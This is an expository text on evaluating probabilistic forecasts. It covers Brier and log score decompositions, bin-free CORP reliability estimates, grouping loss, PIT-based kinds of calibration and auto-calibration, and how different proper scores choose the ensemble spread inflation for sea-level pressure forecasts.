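Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, give an example with ten days, five of them wet. Forecaster B says 20% on five days, one of which is wet, and 80% on the other five, four of which are wet. Forecaster C says 50% on six days, three of which are wet, and is certain and correct on the other four. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their scores differ only in refinement (uncertainty minus resolution), the penalty left after removing the reliability term. C has the better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.16. On the spherical score, measured as the shortfall from the best possible value, B is very slightly ahead, 0.1754 against 0.1757.

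Foster and Hart prove that if the reliability term of the Brier score, which measures calibration, is small, then it is also small under every bounded proper rule, meaning one whose penalties stay within fixed limits. If the term is K under the Brier score, it is at most M√K under another bounded rule, where M measures how far apart that rule's penalties for two forecasts can be. For rules whose penalties change smoothly with the forecast, the limit is a constant multiple of K. The result does not cover the log score, which is unbounded. A forecaster who gives a 0% chance of rain on 1,000 days, one of which is wet, has a Brier reliability term of one millionth but an infinite log score.

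An evaluator who finds good calibration under the Brier score therefore doesn't need to check it again for other bounded rules. Whether one forecaster appears better informed than another can depend on the rule, so that finding needs more care.

### Finding the terms without bins

Murphy's formula groups the days by stated probability, which works if a forecaster uses only a few round numbers. But many statistical models produce a different probability every day, such as 41.7% and then 38.2%. Each group then contains a single day, and its frequency of rain is either 0 or 1. As a result, the reliability term equals the whole Brier score and the resolution equals the uncertainty, whether the forecasts are good or bad.

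Evaluators usually respond by sorting the probabilities into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, show that the results can depend heavily on the number of bins. They used one-day-ahead rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, over 86 days in the summer of 2016. For one forecasting method, plots of observed frequency against stated probability looked drastically different with 9, 10 and 11 bins. Siegert explains that binning also replaces each forecast with the average of its bin, so the three terms add up to the score of the averaged forecasts, not of the forecasts originally issued.

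Dimitriadis and colleagues replace the bins with isotonic regression, which assumes only that the chance of rain never falls as the stated probability rises. The evaluator sorts the days by stated probability and starts with each day as its own group, with a rain frequency of 1 if the day was wet and 0 if it was dry. Wherever the frequency falls from one group to the next, the evaluator merges the two groups and gives them their combined frequency, and repeats this until no falls remain. For example, if the forecasts for five days are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and the second, fourth and fifth days are wet, the frequencies start as 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. Merging the second and third days gives 0, ½, ½, 1 and 1, so no more merging is needed.

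The merged frequencies are the relabelled forecasts, and the three terms follow by subtraction as before. This method, called CORP, does not require the evaluator to choose bins. No other relabelling that preserves the order of the forecasts has a lower average penalty under any proper score. The terms always add up exactly, and reliability and resolution are never negative. For the 100 days above, where the frequency of rain rises with the forecast, CORP gives the same terms as Murphy's method.

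The table shows its results for four forecasting methods at Niamey.

| Method | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European weather centre's 52 simulations | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 | 0.266 |
| Climatological reference | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 | 0.234 |
| Statistically corrected simulations | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 | 0.232 |
| Statistical model using past data only | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 | 0.206 |

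The simulations have the worst total score, worse than the 0.244 from forecasting the overall frequency of rain every day. The split shows that most of the problem is miscalibration. When 21 to 42 of the 52 simulations produced rain, a forecast probability of 40% to 81%, it rained about 48% of the time. Perfectly recalibrating their probabilities would lower the simulations' score to 0.200, better than the climatological reference at 0.212 and the corrected simulations at 0.214. The actual correction removed most of the miscalibration but also lost about a third of the resolution.

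These figures overstate how good the relabelled forecasts are, because the same 86 outcomes are used both to relabel the forecasts and to score them. For the same reason, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will usually have a reliability term above zero in a short record. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore draw bands around their plots to show how far a calibrated forecaster's curve could stray by chance.

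The total score is easier to estimate than its calibration part. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) show this in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, where the evaluator can learn only whether a hidden probability exceeds one chosen threshold. An evaluator who draws the threshold at random for each forecast can still estimate the Brier score without bias, because the score is twice the average loss of umbrella carriers with evenly spread thresholds, and each query shows what one such carrier would have done. The estimate of calibration error in the same setting is biased, though the bias shrinks as the number of forecasts grows.

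### Information lost inside a forecast

Resolution measures how well a forecaster sorted the days, but not how much better they could have done. In the 100-day example, suppose 20 of the 40 days marked 60% had a westerly wind, and 16 of these were wet. The other 20 had an easterly wind, and 4 were wet. A forecaster who could see the wind could have stated 80% and 20%. Stating one number for both kinds of day added 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.036 to the forecaster's Brier score, nine times the reliability term.

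Statisticians call this the grouping loss. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) defines it for any proper score as the information lost in going from the forecaster's inputs, such as the wind, to the stated probability. The expected score is then the sum of the reliability term, the grouping loss and the uncertainty that remains once the inputs are known. In the example, these are 0.004, 0.036 and 0.118, which add up to 0.158.

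In their own, more extreme example, half of all cases have a 90% chance of a yes and half have a 10% chance, but the forecaster always says 50%. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25, of which 0.16 is grouping loss. Relabelling the stated probabilities cannot reduce this part, because both kinds of case get the same forecast. The forecaster has to go back to the inputs to distinguish them.

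Even the remaining uncertainty is irreducible only for the given inputs. If humidity also affects rainfall, a forecaster who measures it can lower the 0.118 further. The grouping loss is hard to measure outside a simulation, because an evaluator needs a good estimate of the chance of rain for each combination of inputs. In 2023, Alexandre Perez-Lebel and colleagues proposed estimating a lower bound instead.

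### Can the reliability term serve as a score?

The reliability term penalizes only miscalibration, so ranking forecasters by it can favor worse forecasts. The constant 26% forecast has a reliability term of 0, while the much more useful forecaster has 0.004. The same problem arises when the forecasts of B and C in Foster and Hart's example are averaged. The average is 35% on three days that all stay dry and 65% on three days that all turn out wet, so it is miscalibrated although B and C are not. Yet its Brier score is 0.11, better than either of theirs, so ranking by reliability would put the best of the three forecasts last.

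The reliability term is also not proper, because a dishonest forecast can improve it. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 90% on five days and 10% on five others, independently from day to day. If they forecast those probabilities, the observed frequencies will differ from 90% and 10% by chance, and the expected reliability term is 0.018. If they forecast 50% on all ten days, the days form a single larger group whose frequency fluctuates less, and the expected term falls to 0.009, but the expected Brier score worsens from 0.09 to 0.25.

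A forecaster can also improve the reliability term by deliberately misstating later forecasts. Over the 100 days, it rained on only 20 of the 40 days marked 60%. Suppose that rain is practically certain on each of the next ten days. Honest forecasts of 100% would leave the reliability term at 0.0036. Forecasts of 60% would bring that group to 30 wet days out of 50 and reduce the reliability term to zero, but the Brier score over the 110 days would be 0.158 instead of 0.144.

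The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985) that a calibration score is improper over a short run because it gives forecasters an incentive to ignore relevant evidence and rely on the more predictable frequencies of a larger class of cases. The ten-day example is one case of this.

Seidenfeld thought long-run calibration gave no reason to prefer one forecaster's opinions to another's. Dawid had proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that forecasters whose probabilities are coherent, meaning they obey the rules of probability, expect to be well calibrated. Two such forecasters can disagree about tomorrow's rain while each is almost certain of being well calibrated in the long run. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that even a forecaster with no opinion about the weather can guarantee good long-run calibration, whatever the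 outcomes, by following a procedure that partly randomises the forecasts.

Research on image classifiers, which assign probabilities to the possible contents of a photograph, provides a real example. In 2022, Chirag Gupta and Aaditya Ramdas used calibration error alone to compare methods for relabelling these probabilities. The method they rated best relabels each category's probability separately and does not make the results add up to one. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined this method with the full split of the Brier score. On photographs from 100 categories, the method cut the average reliability term from 0.039 to 0.003 (both in hundredths), but it more than doubled the Brier score and reduced the share of photographs labelled correctly from 77.5% to 48.3%. A smoothed form of isotonic regression reduced the reliability term only to 0.033, but it slightly improved the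 Brier score and left accuracy almost unchanged.

Resin concludes that evaluators should read calibration error alongside the other parts of the split. Used this way, the reliability term is still valuable, because it identifies a fault that people can correct without knowing anything about the weather. In one of Foster and Hart's procedures, a person waits for the forecaster to state a probability, then announces how often it rained on earlier days with the same forecast. Under smooth proper rules, the resulting score approaches the forecaster's refinement, which is 0.154 in the 100-day example, but such a procedure cannot supply the missing information about the wind.

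The reliability term also reflects how much people lose by acting on the forecasts. On the 40 days when the forecaster says 60%, it rains only 50% of the time. People who carry an umbrella at any probability above 30% lose nothing by trusting the forecast, since they would carry one either way. Those with a threshold of 55% carry one on all 40 days and would have done better to leave it at home. Only people with thresholds between 50% and 60% are worse off for trusting the forecast, and their total regret, averaged over all 100 days, is 0.002, half the reliability term. Foster and Hart prove the general result that the calibration part of a proper score equals the regret of the people whose decisions define that score.

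## Four simulated forecasters with the same calibration

Unlike a rain forecast, a forecast of a numerical outcome has a centre and a spread, and a forecaster can get one right and the other wrong. Calibration is also harder to check. A forecaster may never issue the same distribution twice, so there may be no groups of identical forecasts to compare with the outcomes. Evaluators usually pool all the forecasts in one histogram instead. Gneiting and colleagues designed a simulation in which four very different forecasters all pass this check.

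### The set-up

In each of 10,000 rounds, a computer draws a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. In weather forecasting, μ would summarise everything anyone could observe today about tomorrow's weather. In the table, N(m, v) is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v.

| Forecaster | Forecast in each round |
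|---|---|
| Ideal | N(μ, 1) |
| Climatological | N(0, 2), whatever μ is |
| Unfocused | an equal mixture of N(μ, 1) and N(μ + τ, 1), where τ is +1 or −1 with equal chance |
| Hamill's | N(μ + ½, 1), N(μ − ½, 1) or N(μ, 1.69), each with a chance of one third |

The ideal forecaster knows μ and forecasts the true distribution. The climatological forecaster knows only the long-run distribution of outcomes, which has variance 2 because the variance of μ adds to the variance of outcomes around μ. The unfocused forecaster knows μ but puts half of the probability on a second bell curve centered one unit above or below μ.

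Hamill's forecaster is named after the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, who published a similar example in 2001. It is a master forecaster who assigns each round's forecast to one of three students at random. Two students misplace the centre by half a unit. The third has the right centre but states a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1.

### The probability integral transform

The probability integral transform, or PIT, is the forecast's cumulative probability at the outcome, F(y). If the forecast for noon is normal with mean 25 °C and standard deviation 3 °C and the temperature reaches 29 °C, the PIT is 0.91. An outcome at the forecast's median has a PIT of 0.5, and an outcome far into either tail has a PIT near 0 or 1.

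If every forecast is the true distribution, the PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The PIT is at most p exactly when the outcome is at or below the forecast's p-quantile, and a correct forecast gives that event a probability of p. Each tenth of the range therefore gets about a tenth of the values, which makes the histogram flat. The histogram is flat even if the true distribution changes every round, so an evaluator can pool all rounds. Dawid proposed this check in 1984. A hump in the histogram suggests that the forecasts are too wide, a U shape that they are too narrow, and a slope that they are biased.

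The ideal forecaster's histogram is flat for this reason. The climatological forecaster's is also flat, because over many rounds the outcomes follow N(0, 2).

The unfocused forecaster's errors cancel exactly. The outcome falls below the forecast's median, μ + ½, 69% of the time when the second curve is too high, and below the median, μ − ½, 31% of the time when that curve is too low. Over all rounds, it falls below the stated median half the time. The same holds for other quantiles because the two kinds of forecast have the same shape, one unit apart. If the p-quantile lies x above μ in the first case, it lies x − 1 above μ in the second. The outcome falls below it with probability Φ(x) in the first case and Φ(x − 1) in the second, and these average to p.

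The errors of Hamill's forecaster nearly cancel. The histogram slopes down for the student who forecasts too high and up for the one who forecasts too low. Their average is U-shaped, with a height of 0.88 in the middle, compared with 1 for a flat histogram. The third student's histogram is a hump with a height of 1.30 in the middle, which brings the average of all three there to 1.02. Gneiting and colleagues calculate that the share of PIT values below p never differs from p by more than 0.0032. With 10,000 rounds, chance alone can easily produce larger differences.

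The table shows how the four forecasters did. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside the stated interval.

| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% interval | Coverage of 90% interval | Width of 50% interval | Width of 90% interval | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 1.35 | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 1.91 | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |
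| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 1.52 | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 1.49 | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |

Coverage does not distinguish the forecasters, because the coverage of the 90% interval is just the share of PIT values between 0.05 and 0.95. The interval widths and the scores do, and both scores rank the forecasters in the same order. The climatological forecaster ranks last, behind Hamill's, even though its PIT histogram is exactly flat in the long run and Hamill's is not.

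James Mitchell and Kenneth Wallis objected in *Evaluating density forecasts* that the example is unrealistic, partly because successive rounds are unrelated. In an economic series, much of what a forecaster can know comes from earlier outcomes, so a climatological forecaster's PIT values would tend to stay high or low for several rounds in a row, and an evaluator could notice.

Tsyplakov (2011) replied, in a comment also called *Evaluating density forecasts*, with a series in which each outcome depends on the previous one through a formula that thoroughly scrambles it. Ordinary tests on PIT values detect no pattern, so an evaluator relying on them would accept N(0, 1) as a good forecast every time. A forecaster who knew the formula could correctly give a much narrower distribution, and comparing average scores would show the difference.

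### Three kinds of calibration

The simulation led Gneiting and colleagues to distinguish three kinds of calibration. Each compares the forecast F with the true distribution G on average over many rounds. For each kind, the table names one forecaster who passes and one who fails. Two of these forecasters are new. The sign-biased forecaster knows μ but reverses its sign, stating N(−μ, 1). The mean-biased forecaster states N(μ + τ, 1), where τ is again +1 or −1 at random.

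| Kind | Condition | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | G(F⁻¹(p)) averages p, for every probability p | Unfocused | Sign-biased |
| Exceedance | G⁻¹(F(x)) averages x, for every threshold x | Mean-biased | Climatological |
| Marginal | F(x) and G(x) have the same average, for every threshold x | Sign-biased | Unfocused |

Probabilistic calibration means that outcomes fall below the stated 10% quantile in 10% of rounds, and likewise for every other quantile. A flat PIT histogram shows this property. The sign-biased forecaster fails badly, because its 90% intervals would contain the outcome only 54% of the time.

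Exceedance calibration starts from a threshold, such as x = 2. The climatological forecaster gives the outcome a 92% chance of staying below 2. In a given round, the value that the outcome really has a 92% chance of staying below is μ + 1.41. Over many rounds this value averages 1.41 instead of the required 2, so the climatological forecaster is not exceedance calibrated. For the mean-biased forecaster, the corresponding value is 2 − τ, which does average 2.

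Marginal calibration compares the long-run mixture of all the forecasts with the long-run distribution of outcomes. Reversing the sign of μ does not change how often each value of μ appears, so the sign-biased forecasts average out to N(0, 2), which is the distribution of the outcomes. The unfocused forecasts average out to a distribution that is too wide, with variance 2.5.

The three kinds of calibration are logically independent, and Gneiting and colleagues give an example of every combination of passes and failures. An evaluator can check marginal calibration by plotting the average forecast distribution against the distribution of observed outcomes. In the simulation, the unfocused forecaster and Hamill's forecaster failed this check, but the climatological forecaster passed. There is no obvious way to check exceedance calibration on real data, because it depends on the true distribution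 in each round, and an evaluator sees only one outcome from that distribution.

### Maximising sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting and colleagues applied their rule of maximising sharpness subject to calibration to 5,136 forecasts of wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington. A simple method that started from the latest wind speed had 90% intervals that averaged 7.51 metres per second wide and contained 89.2% of outcomes. A method that also used measurements from nearby weather towers had intervals that averaged 5.31 metres per second wide and contained 88.4%. The second method also had a lower CRPS, at 0.97 against 1.20.

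They also conjectured that maximising sharpness subject to calibration is equivalent to issuing ideal forecasts. They deliberately left this loose because they did not know which kind of calibration it would require. In a weaker version, any sufficiently calibrated forecaster states at least as much spread, on average, as the ideal one. They proved this version for climatological forecasters, with variance as the measure of spread, and showed that none of the three kinds of calibration is enough by itself for it to hold.

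In their counterexample for probabilistic calibration, the true distribution is normal with mean 0 every day, and its standard deviation alternates between 1 on volatile days and ¼ on quiet days. On volatile days, the forecaster states an equal mixture of two normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviations of 1 and ½. On quiet days, the forecaster states the same shape at half the width. The PIT histogram is exactly flat. The 90% intervals contain the outcome on 81% of volatile days and 99% of quiet days, which averages 90%. The stated variance averages 0.39, and the true variance averages 0.53. The forecaster is sharper than the ideal one because overconfidence on volatile days removes more variance than excess caution on quiet days adds.

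Marginal calibration is even easier to exploit. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (Machete, 2011) describes an outcome equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A forecaster who picks one of ten equal slices at random each day, and declares the outcome must lie in it, is marginally calibrated. But the stated variance is a hundredth of the true one, and the outcome falls outside the stated slice nine times out of ten.

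Machete also shows that whether a forecaster is sharper than the ideal one can depend on the measure of sharpness. For the same outcome, suppose a forecaster puts half the probability below ⅓ and half above it on odd days, and does the same with ⅔ on even days. This forecaster has a flat PIT histogram. The forecasts are less sharp than the true distribution by variance, which is slightly larger, but sharper by entropy, the measure associated with the log score, which is lower.

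Pal (2009), in *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration*, offered a proof that probabilistic calibration is enough for the weaker version. The 2007 counterexample contradicts this, and Machete reports that Pal published another counterexample in 2010. The proof treats a PIT value as independent of the round that produced it, but with the alternating forecaster above, a PIT value near 0 or 1 is much more likely to come from a volatile day.

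In 2007 it was unknown whether a forecaster other than the climatological one could be both probabilistically and marginally calibrated and yet sharper than the ideal forecaster. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) gives an example showing that this is possible, at least when outcomes have a finite range. In the example, the outcome lies between 0 and 3, and there are three equally common types of round. Both the forecast and the true distribution spread probability evenly within each unit interval.

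| Type of round | Forecast for 0–1, 1–2 and 2–3 | Truth for 0–1, 1–2 and 2–3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| B | 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
| C | 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

The forecasts and the truth both average one third for each interval, so the forecaster is marginally calibrated, and the PIT histogram is flat. The average variance is 0.708 for the forecasts and 0.743 for the true distributions. This example also contradicts a purported proof in Machete's paper that only ideal and climatological forecasters can pass both tests.

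### Auto-calibration

These counterexamples all work because the conditions average over rounds with different forecasts, so opposite errors can cancel. Tsyplakov proposed looking at each forecast separately. A forecaster is auto-calibrated if, on the occasions when they issue the distribution F, the outcomes follow F. For rain forecasts, this is ordinary calibration.

The ideal and climatological forecasters are auto-calibrated, but the unfocused forecaster and Hamill's forecaster are not. Suppose the unfocused forecaster issues an equal mixture of curves centred on 1.5 and 2.5. Then μ is either 1.5 or 2.5, and 1.5 is about seven times as likely, so the curve centred on 1.5 is the true one 88% of the time. Outcomes after this forecast average 1.62, although the forecast has a mean of 2. The failure is easier to detect in Hamill's forecaster, because an evaluator only needs to sort the rounds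 by the stated standard deviation. The 90% intervals contain 97% of outcomes when that standard deviation is 1.3 and 86% when it is 1.

Gneiting and Resin prove that auto-calibration implies both probabilistic and marginal calibration. In the example with three types of round, the forecasts have both of these properties but are not auto-calibrated. After a type A forecast, for instance, the outcome lands in the middle interval 10% of the time instead of the stated 25%. For yes/no events such as rain, probabilistic calibration and auto-calibration are equivalent.

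Gneiting and Resin also find that a user who sees only one feature of an auto-calibrated forecast can take it at face value if it is the mean, a quantile or the probability of passing a threshold, but not if it is the variance, the standard deviation or the width of the middle 50% interval. For example, the ideal forecaster always states a variance of 1. Someone who hears only this number sees outcomes that vary around 0 with a variance of 2, and might conclude that the forecaster is overconfident. The climatological forecaster's stated variance of 2 would look exactly right. Judging uncertainty estimates without the point predictions can therefore make the better forecaster look worse.

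Auto-calibration does not require a forecaster to use all the available information. Tsyplakov (2015), in *Theoretical guidelines for a partially informed forecast examiner*, argues that an outside examiner can often test only for auto-calibration. For example, someone evaluating the inflation forecasts of Sweden's central bank can see the forecasts and the outcomes, but cannot know everything the bank's staff knew.

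### When the score measures sharpness alone

Auto-calibration gives an exact link between scores and sharpness. Take all the rounds in which an auto-calibrated forecaster issues F. The outcomes in those rounds follow F, so the average penalty is S(F, F), which is by definition the entropy H(F). Averaging over all the forecasts gives

expected score = average of H(F).

The right-hand side contains no outcomes, so anyone could calculate it before the first round. For a normal forecast with standard deviation σ, the entropy is log σ + 1.42 under the log score and 0.56σ under the CRPS. The ideal forecaster therefore has an expected log score of 1.42 and an expected CRPS of 0.56, while the climatological forecaster has 1.77 and 0.80. The simulated averages differ from these values only by chance.

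If a forecaster is not auto-calibrated, the expected score is the average of H(C) plus the average of d(F, C), where C is again the distribution of outcomes given the forecast F. The average of d(F, C) is the reliability term in Bröcker's decomposition.

Tsyplakov used this link to settle the conjecture. Under any proper score, the ideal forecaster has the lowest expected score among forecasters with the same information. An auto-calibrated forecaster's expected score equals the average entropy of its forecasts, so the ideal forecaster must also be the sharpest of the auto-calibrated ones. The conjecture is therefore true if calibration means auto-calibration and sharpness means low entropy. This covers the original version, which measured sharpness by variance, because variance is the entropy of squared error. Tsyplakov also shows that an ideal forecaster who gains information never becomes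 less sharp on average.

Interval width does not have this property. *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (Syrjänen, 2025) reports a 2026 result by Jordan that better-informed forecasters can have wider central intervals on average. Suppose a firm loses 100 on 4% of days and nothing on the others. A climatological forecaster's 90% interval, which leaves out 5% at each end, runs from 0 to 0. A better-informed forecaster knows that the risk is 10% on two days in five and zero otherwise, so their interval runs from 0 to 100 on the risky days and has an average width of 40 across all days.

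A match between a forecaster's expected log score and the entropy of its forecasts does not prove auto-calibration. The unfocused forecaster is not auto-calibrated, yet its score and entropy match, because the two halves of its mixture are mirror images and the average penalty is the same whichever half is the true distribution. Tsyplakov concedes that the sharpness principle is hard to apply, since few forecasters are perfectly auto-calibrated.

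*The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) extends the simulation with forecasters who know different amounts. One sees only a noisy measurement of μ but treats it as exact, and so forecasts a normal distribution with variance 1 centered on the measured value. If the noise has variance ½, the correct forecast is centered on two-thirds of the measured value and has variance 4/3. The table compares the forecasters' expected log scores. Its fourth column, average H(C), is the score each forecaster would have after perfect recalibration.

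| Forecaster | Stated standard deviation | Root mean square error of the stated mean | Average H(C) | Miscalibration | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 1 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.42 |
| Noisy, corrected | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.56 | 0 | 1.56 |
| Noisy, uncorrected | 1 | 1.22 | 1.56 | 0.11 | 1.67 |
| Climatological | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.77 | 0 | 1.77 |
| Sign-biased | 1 | 2.24 | 1.42 | 2.00 | 3.42 |

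The sign-biased forecaster knows as much as the ideal one but has by far the worst score, and anyone who noticed the reversed sign could turn its forecasts into ideal ones. The climatological forecaster knows nothing about the round but has no miscalibration. Calibration measures whether forecasters accurately represent what they know, so the ideal, corrected and climatological forecasters are all perfectly calibrated even though they know very different amounts.

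These three forecasters each state a standard deviation equal to the typical error of their stated mean. Their log scores still differ by up to 0.35, only because some of their point predictions are closer to the outcomes than others.

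## Sea-level pressure: scoring the spread around a fixed point forecast

An evaluator can judge the spread of forecasts on its own by giving every forecaster the same point predictions and changing only the spread. Gneiting and Raftery did this with real weather forecasts.

### One inflation factor for 16,015 forecasts

Meteorologists often run a simulation of the atmosphere several times from slightly different starting conditions. The results form an ensemble, and the standard deviation of its members serves as an uncertainty estimate. The University of Washington's ensemble had five members, each starting from a different weather centre's estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. Gneiting and Raftery used its 48-hour forecasts of sea-level pressure over the Pacific Northwest from January to June 2000. Each of their 16,015 records contains the five forecasts and the measured pressure.

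The ensemble mean, the average of the five members, had a root-mean-square error of 3.30 millibars (mb). The spread, measured as the square root of the average ensemble variance, was only 2.13 mb, so the errors were 1.55 times as large as the ensemble suggested. Gneiting and Raftery consider this overconfidence typical because an ensemble captures only some of the sources of uncertainty.

They corrected it by forecasting a normal distribution centred on the ensemble mean, with a standard deviation r times that of the five members, using the same inflation factor r for all records. They then calculated the average score for values of r up to 5, and expected the best value to be above 1 and possibly near 1.55. The last column of the table gives the typical standard deviation implied by the best r, which is r times 2.13 mb.

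| Score | Best r | Implied spread |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 2.41 | 5.13 mb |
| Quadratic | 2.18 | 4.64 mb |
| Spherical | 1.84 | 3.92 mb |
| CRPS | 1.62 | 3.45 mb |
| Linear (improper) | 0.05 | 0.11 mb |
| Probability score (improper) | 0.02 | 0.04 mb |

The probability score, which meteorologists had used to assess ensembles, rewards forecasters for giving high probability to values within 1 mb of the outcome. Anyone who used it or the linear score to choose the spread would have claimed near certainty about sea-level pressure forecasts that typically missed by more than 3 mb.

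Because all the forecasts share the same means, any difference in score comes from the stated spread, and in this sense a proper score can judge an uncertainty estimate separately. But the spread that scores best reflects the error of the stated mean as well as the variation in outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature follows a normal distribution with mean 25 °C and standard deviation 3 °C, and a forecaster must state a mean of 23 °C. The best standard deviation to state is √(3² + 2²), or 3.61 °C, under the log score and 3.66 °C under the CRPS. Stating the true 3 °C gives a worse score on average under both.

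### Why the proper scores disagree

The ensemble's spread was too small by different amounts on different days, so no single r was right for all of them, and the best r depends on how much weight a score gives to each day. If the errors were normal and their true standard deviation were the same multiple of the ensemble's in every record, every strictly proper score would be best at that multiple in the long run.

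Let eᵢ be the error of the ensemble mean in record i and σᵢ the ensemble's standard deviation. Apart from a constant, the average log score is

log r + average of log σᵢ + (1/(2r²)) × average of (eᵢ/σᵢ)².

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

r² = average of (eᵢ/σᵢ)².

The best r under the log score is therefore the root mean square of error divided by spread. An error of 4 mb contributes 4 to the mean square if the spread was 2 mb, but 400 if the spread was 0.2 mb. Gneiting and Raftery report that the ensemble's variance collapsed in a number of records. These records push the best r up to 2.41.

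For the CRPS, the derivative of one record's penalty with respect to r is

σᵢ [2φ(eᵢ/(rσᵢ)) − 1/√π],

where φ is again the standard normal density. The bracket is 0.23 when the error is zero and falls towards −0.56 as the error grows. A negative value means that a larger r would lower the penalty. However extreme the error, a record can thus push r upwards by at most 0.56σᵢ, so a record with a tiny spread has little influence. With r at 1.62, an error of 4 mb contributes −0.38 if the spread was 2 mb and only −0.11 if it was 0.2 mb.

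The ratio of 1.55 also gives more weight to records with a large spread, because its square is the average of (eᵢ/σᵢ)² weighted by σᵢ². This is one reason it is much closer to the best r under the CRPS than to the best r under the log score.

A constructed example ranks the scores in the same order as the study. Suppose the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 3 mb every day, while the ensemble's standard deviation is 2 mb on 90% of days and 0.5 mb on the other 10%. The correct inflation factor is 1.5 on most days and 6 on the rest. The best single factor r is 2.37 under the log score, 1.95 under the quadratic score, 1.61 under the spherical score and 1.56 under the CRPS. The quadratic and spherical scores fall in between because they use the forecast density at the outcome instead of its logarithm. Once that density is practically zero, moving the outcome further away barely changes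 the score.

Some ensembles collapse purely by chance, because five simulations can happen to agree. Suppose the ensemble were perfect, with its five members and the outcome drawn independently from one normal distribution. The mean square error of the ensemble mean would be 1.2 times the true variance, because the average of five draws has some error of its own. The reciprocal of the ensemble variance would average twice its proper value, because some samples happen to lie close together. The average of (eᵢ/σᵢ)² would then be 2.4, so the log score would be best at r = 1.55 even for a perfect ensemble. The match with the ratio in the study is a coincidence.

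Gneiting and Raftery recommend the CRPS as an alternative that is less sensitive to extreme cases. They also mention that Andreas Weigend and Shanming Shi had similar concerns in 2000 and considered leaving the most extreme values out of the average log score.

### Local scale invariance

Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, criticise the CRPS for giving low weight to cases with little uncertainty. To address this, they define a property called local scale invariance. Suppose the true distribution has centre μ and standard deviation σ, and a forecaster states a centre of μ + aσ and a standard deviation of σ + bσ, where a and b are small. A score is locally scale invariant if the extra expected penalty for this error doesn't depend on σ.

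For normal distributions and small a and b, the extra penalty is approximately

a²/2 + b² under the log score,
σ(2a² + b²)/(4√π) under the CRPS.

The log score is therefore locally scale invariant, while the CRPS penalty for the same relative mistake grows in proportion to σ, and the squared-error penalty in proportion to σ². The log score also penalises misstating the spread by a tenth twice as heavily as misplacing the centre by a tenth of a standard deviation, whereas the CRPS penalises it half as heavily.

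Bolin and Wallin illustrate the issue with two quantities whose standard deviations are 0.1 and 1. The table gives the extra expected penalty for a mistake about each. The last column uses the scaled CRPS, their proposed replacement.

| Mistake | Log score | CRPS | Scaled CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating 0.2 instead of 0.1 | 0.318 | 0.009 | 0.137 |
| Stating 1.3 instead of 1 | 0.058 | 0.011 | 0.023 |

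Under the CRPS, overstating the larger standard deviation by 30% is worse than doubling the smaller one, but under the other two scores the doubling is much worse.

With X and X′ standing for independent draws from the forecast, the scaled CRPS as a penalty is

E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ log E|X − X′|.

The first term divides the average distance from the forecast's draws to the outcome by the average distance between the draws, so a large error is penalised less if the forecaster stated a large uncertainty. The second term penalises stating a large uncertainty. Bolin and Wallin prove that this score is strictly proper and locally scale invariant. A meteorologist can calculate it from an ensemble as easily as the CRPS. In the constructed pressure example, its best r is 1.96, between those of the CRPS and the log score, because it gives days with a small spread their full weight but its penalty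 grows in proportion to the error, not to its square.

The weighting matters when people use scores to choose between models. Bolin and Wallin simulated 500 series of 600 observations whose volatility changed over time, and counted how often the true model had a better average score than two models that misstated the scale. The log score and the scaled CRPS identified the true model almost equally often, and the CRPS considerably less often. They also fitted a model to the number of pedestrians on 227 street segments in Stockholm. Leaving out about 20 of the busiest segments halved the average CRPS.

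However, an evaluator may want this weighting. Bolin and Wallin give the example of disease counts in counties of different sizes, where a locally scale invariant score would give each person in a small county more weight than each person in a large one. Similarly, someone who cares about pressure errors in millibars may reasonably give more weight to days on which large errors are possible.

The scaled CRPS also can't score a single-value forecast or an ensemble whose members all coincide, because the average distance between draws is then zero. Adding a small constant inside the logarithm solves this, but someone has to choose the constant. Bolin (2025) has since extended local scale invariance to scores that emphasize extreme outcomes.

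### Splitting the log score into accuracy and match

When forecasters make different point predictions, different combinations of error and spread can produce the same total score. *Accuracy-Reliability Cost Function for Empirical Variance Estimation* (2018) illustrates this problem for the CRPS.

For normal forecasts, the log score can be split so that one part reflects accuracy and the other reflects how well the stated spread matches the errors. Suppose a forecaster always states the same standard deviation σ, and let MSE be the mean square error of their stated means. Without the constant ½ log(2π), their average log score is

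log σ + MSE/(2σ²).

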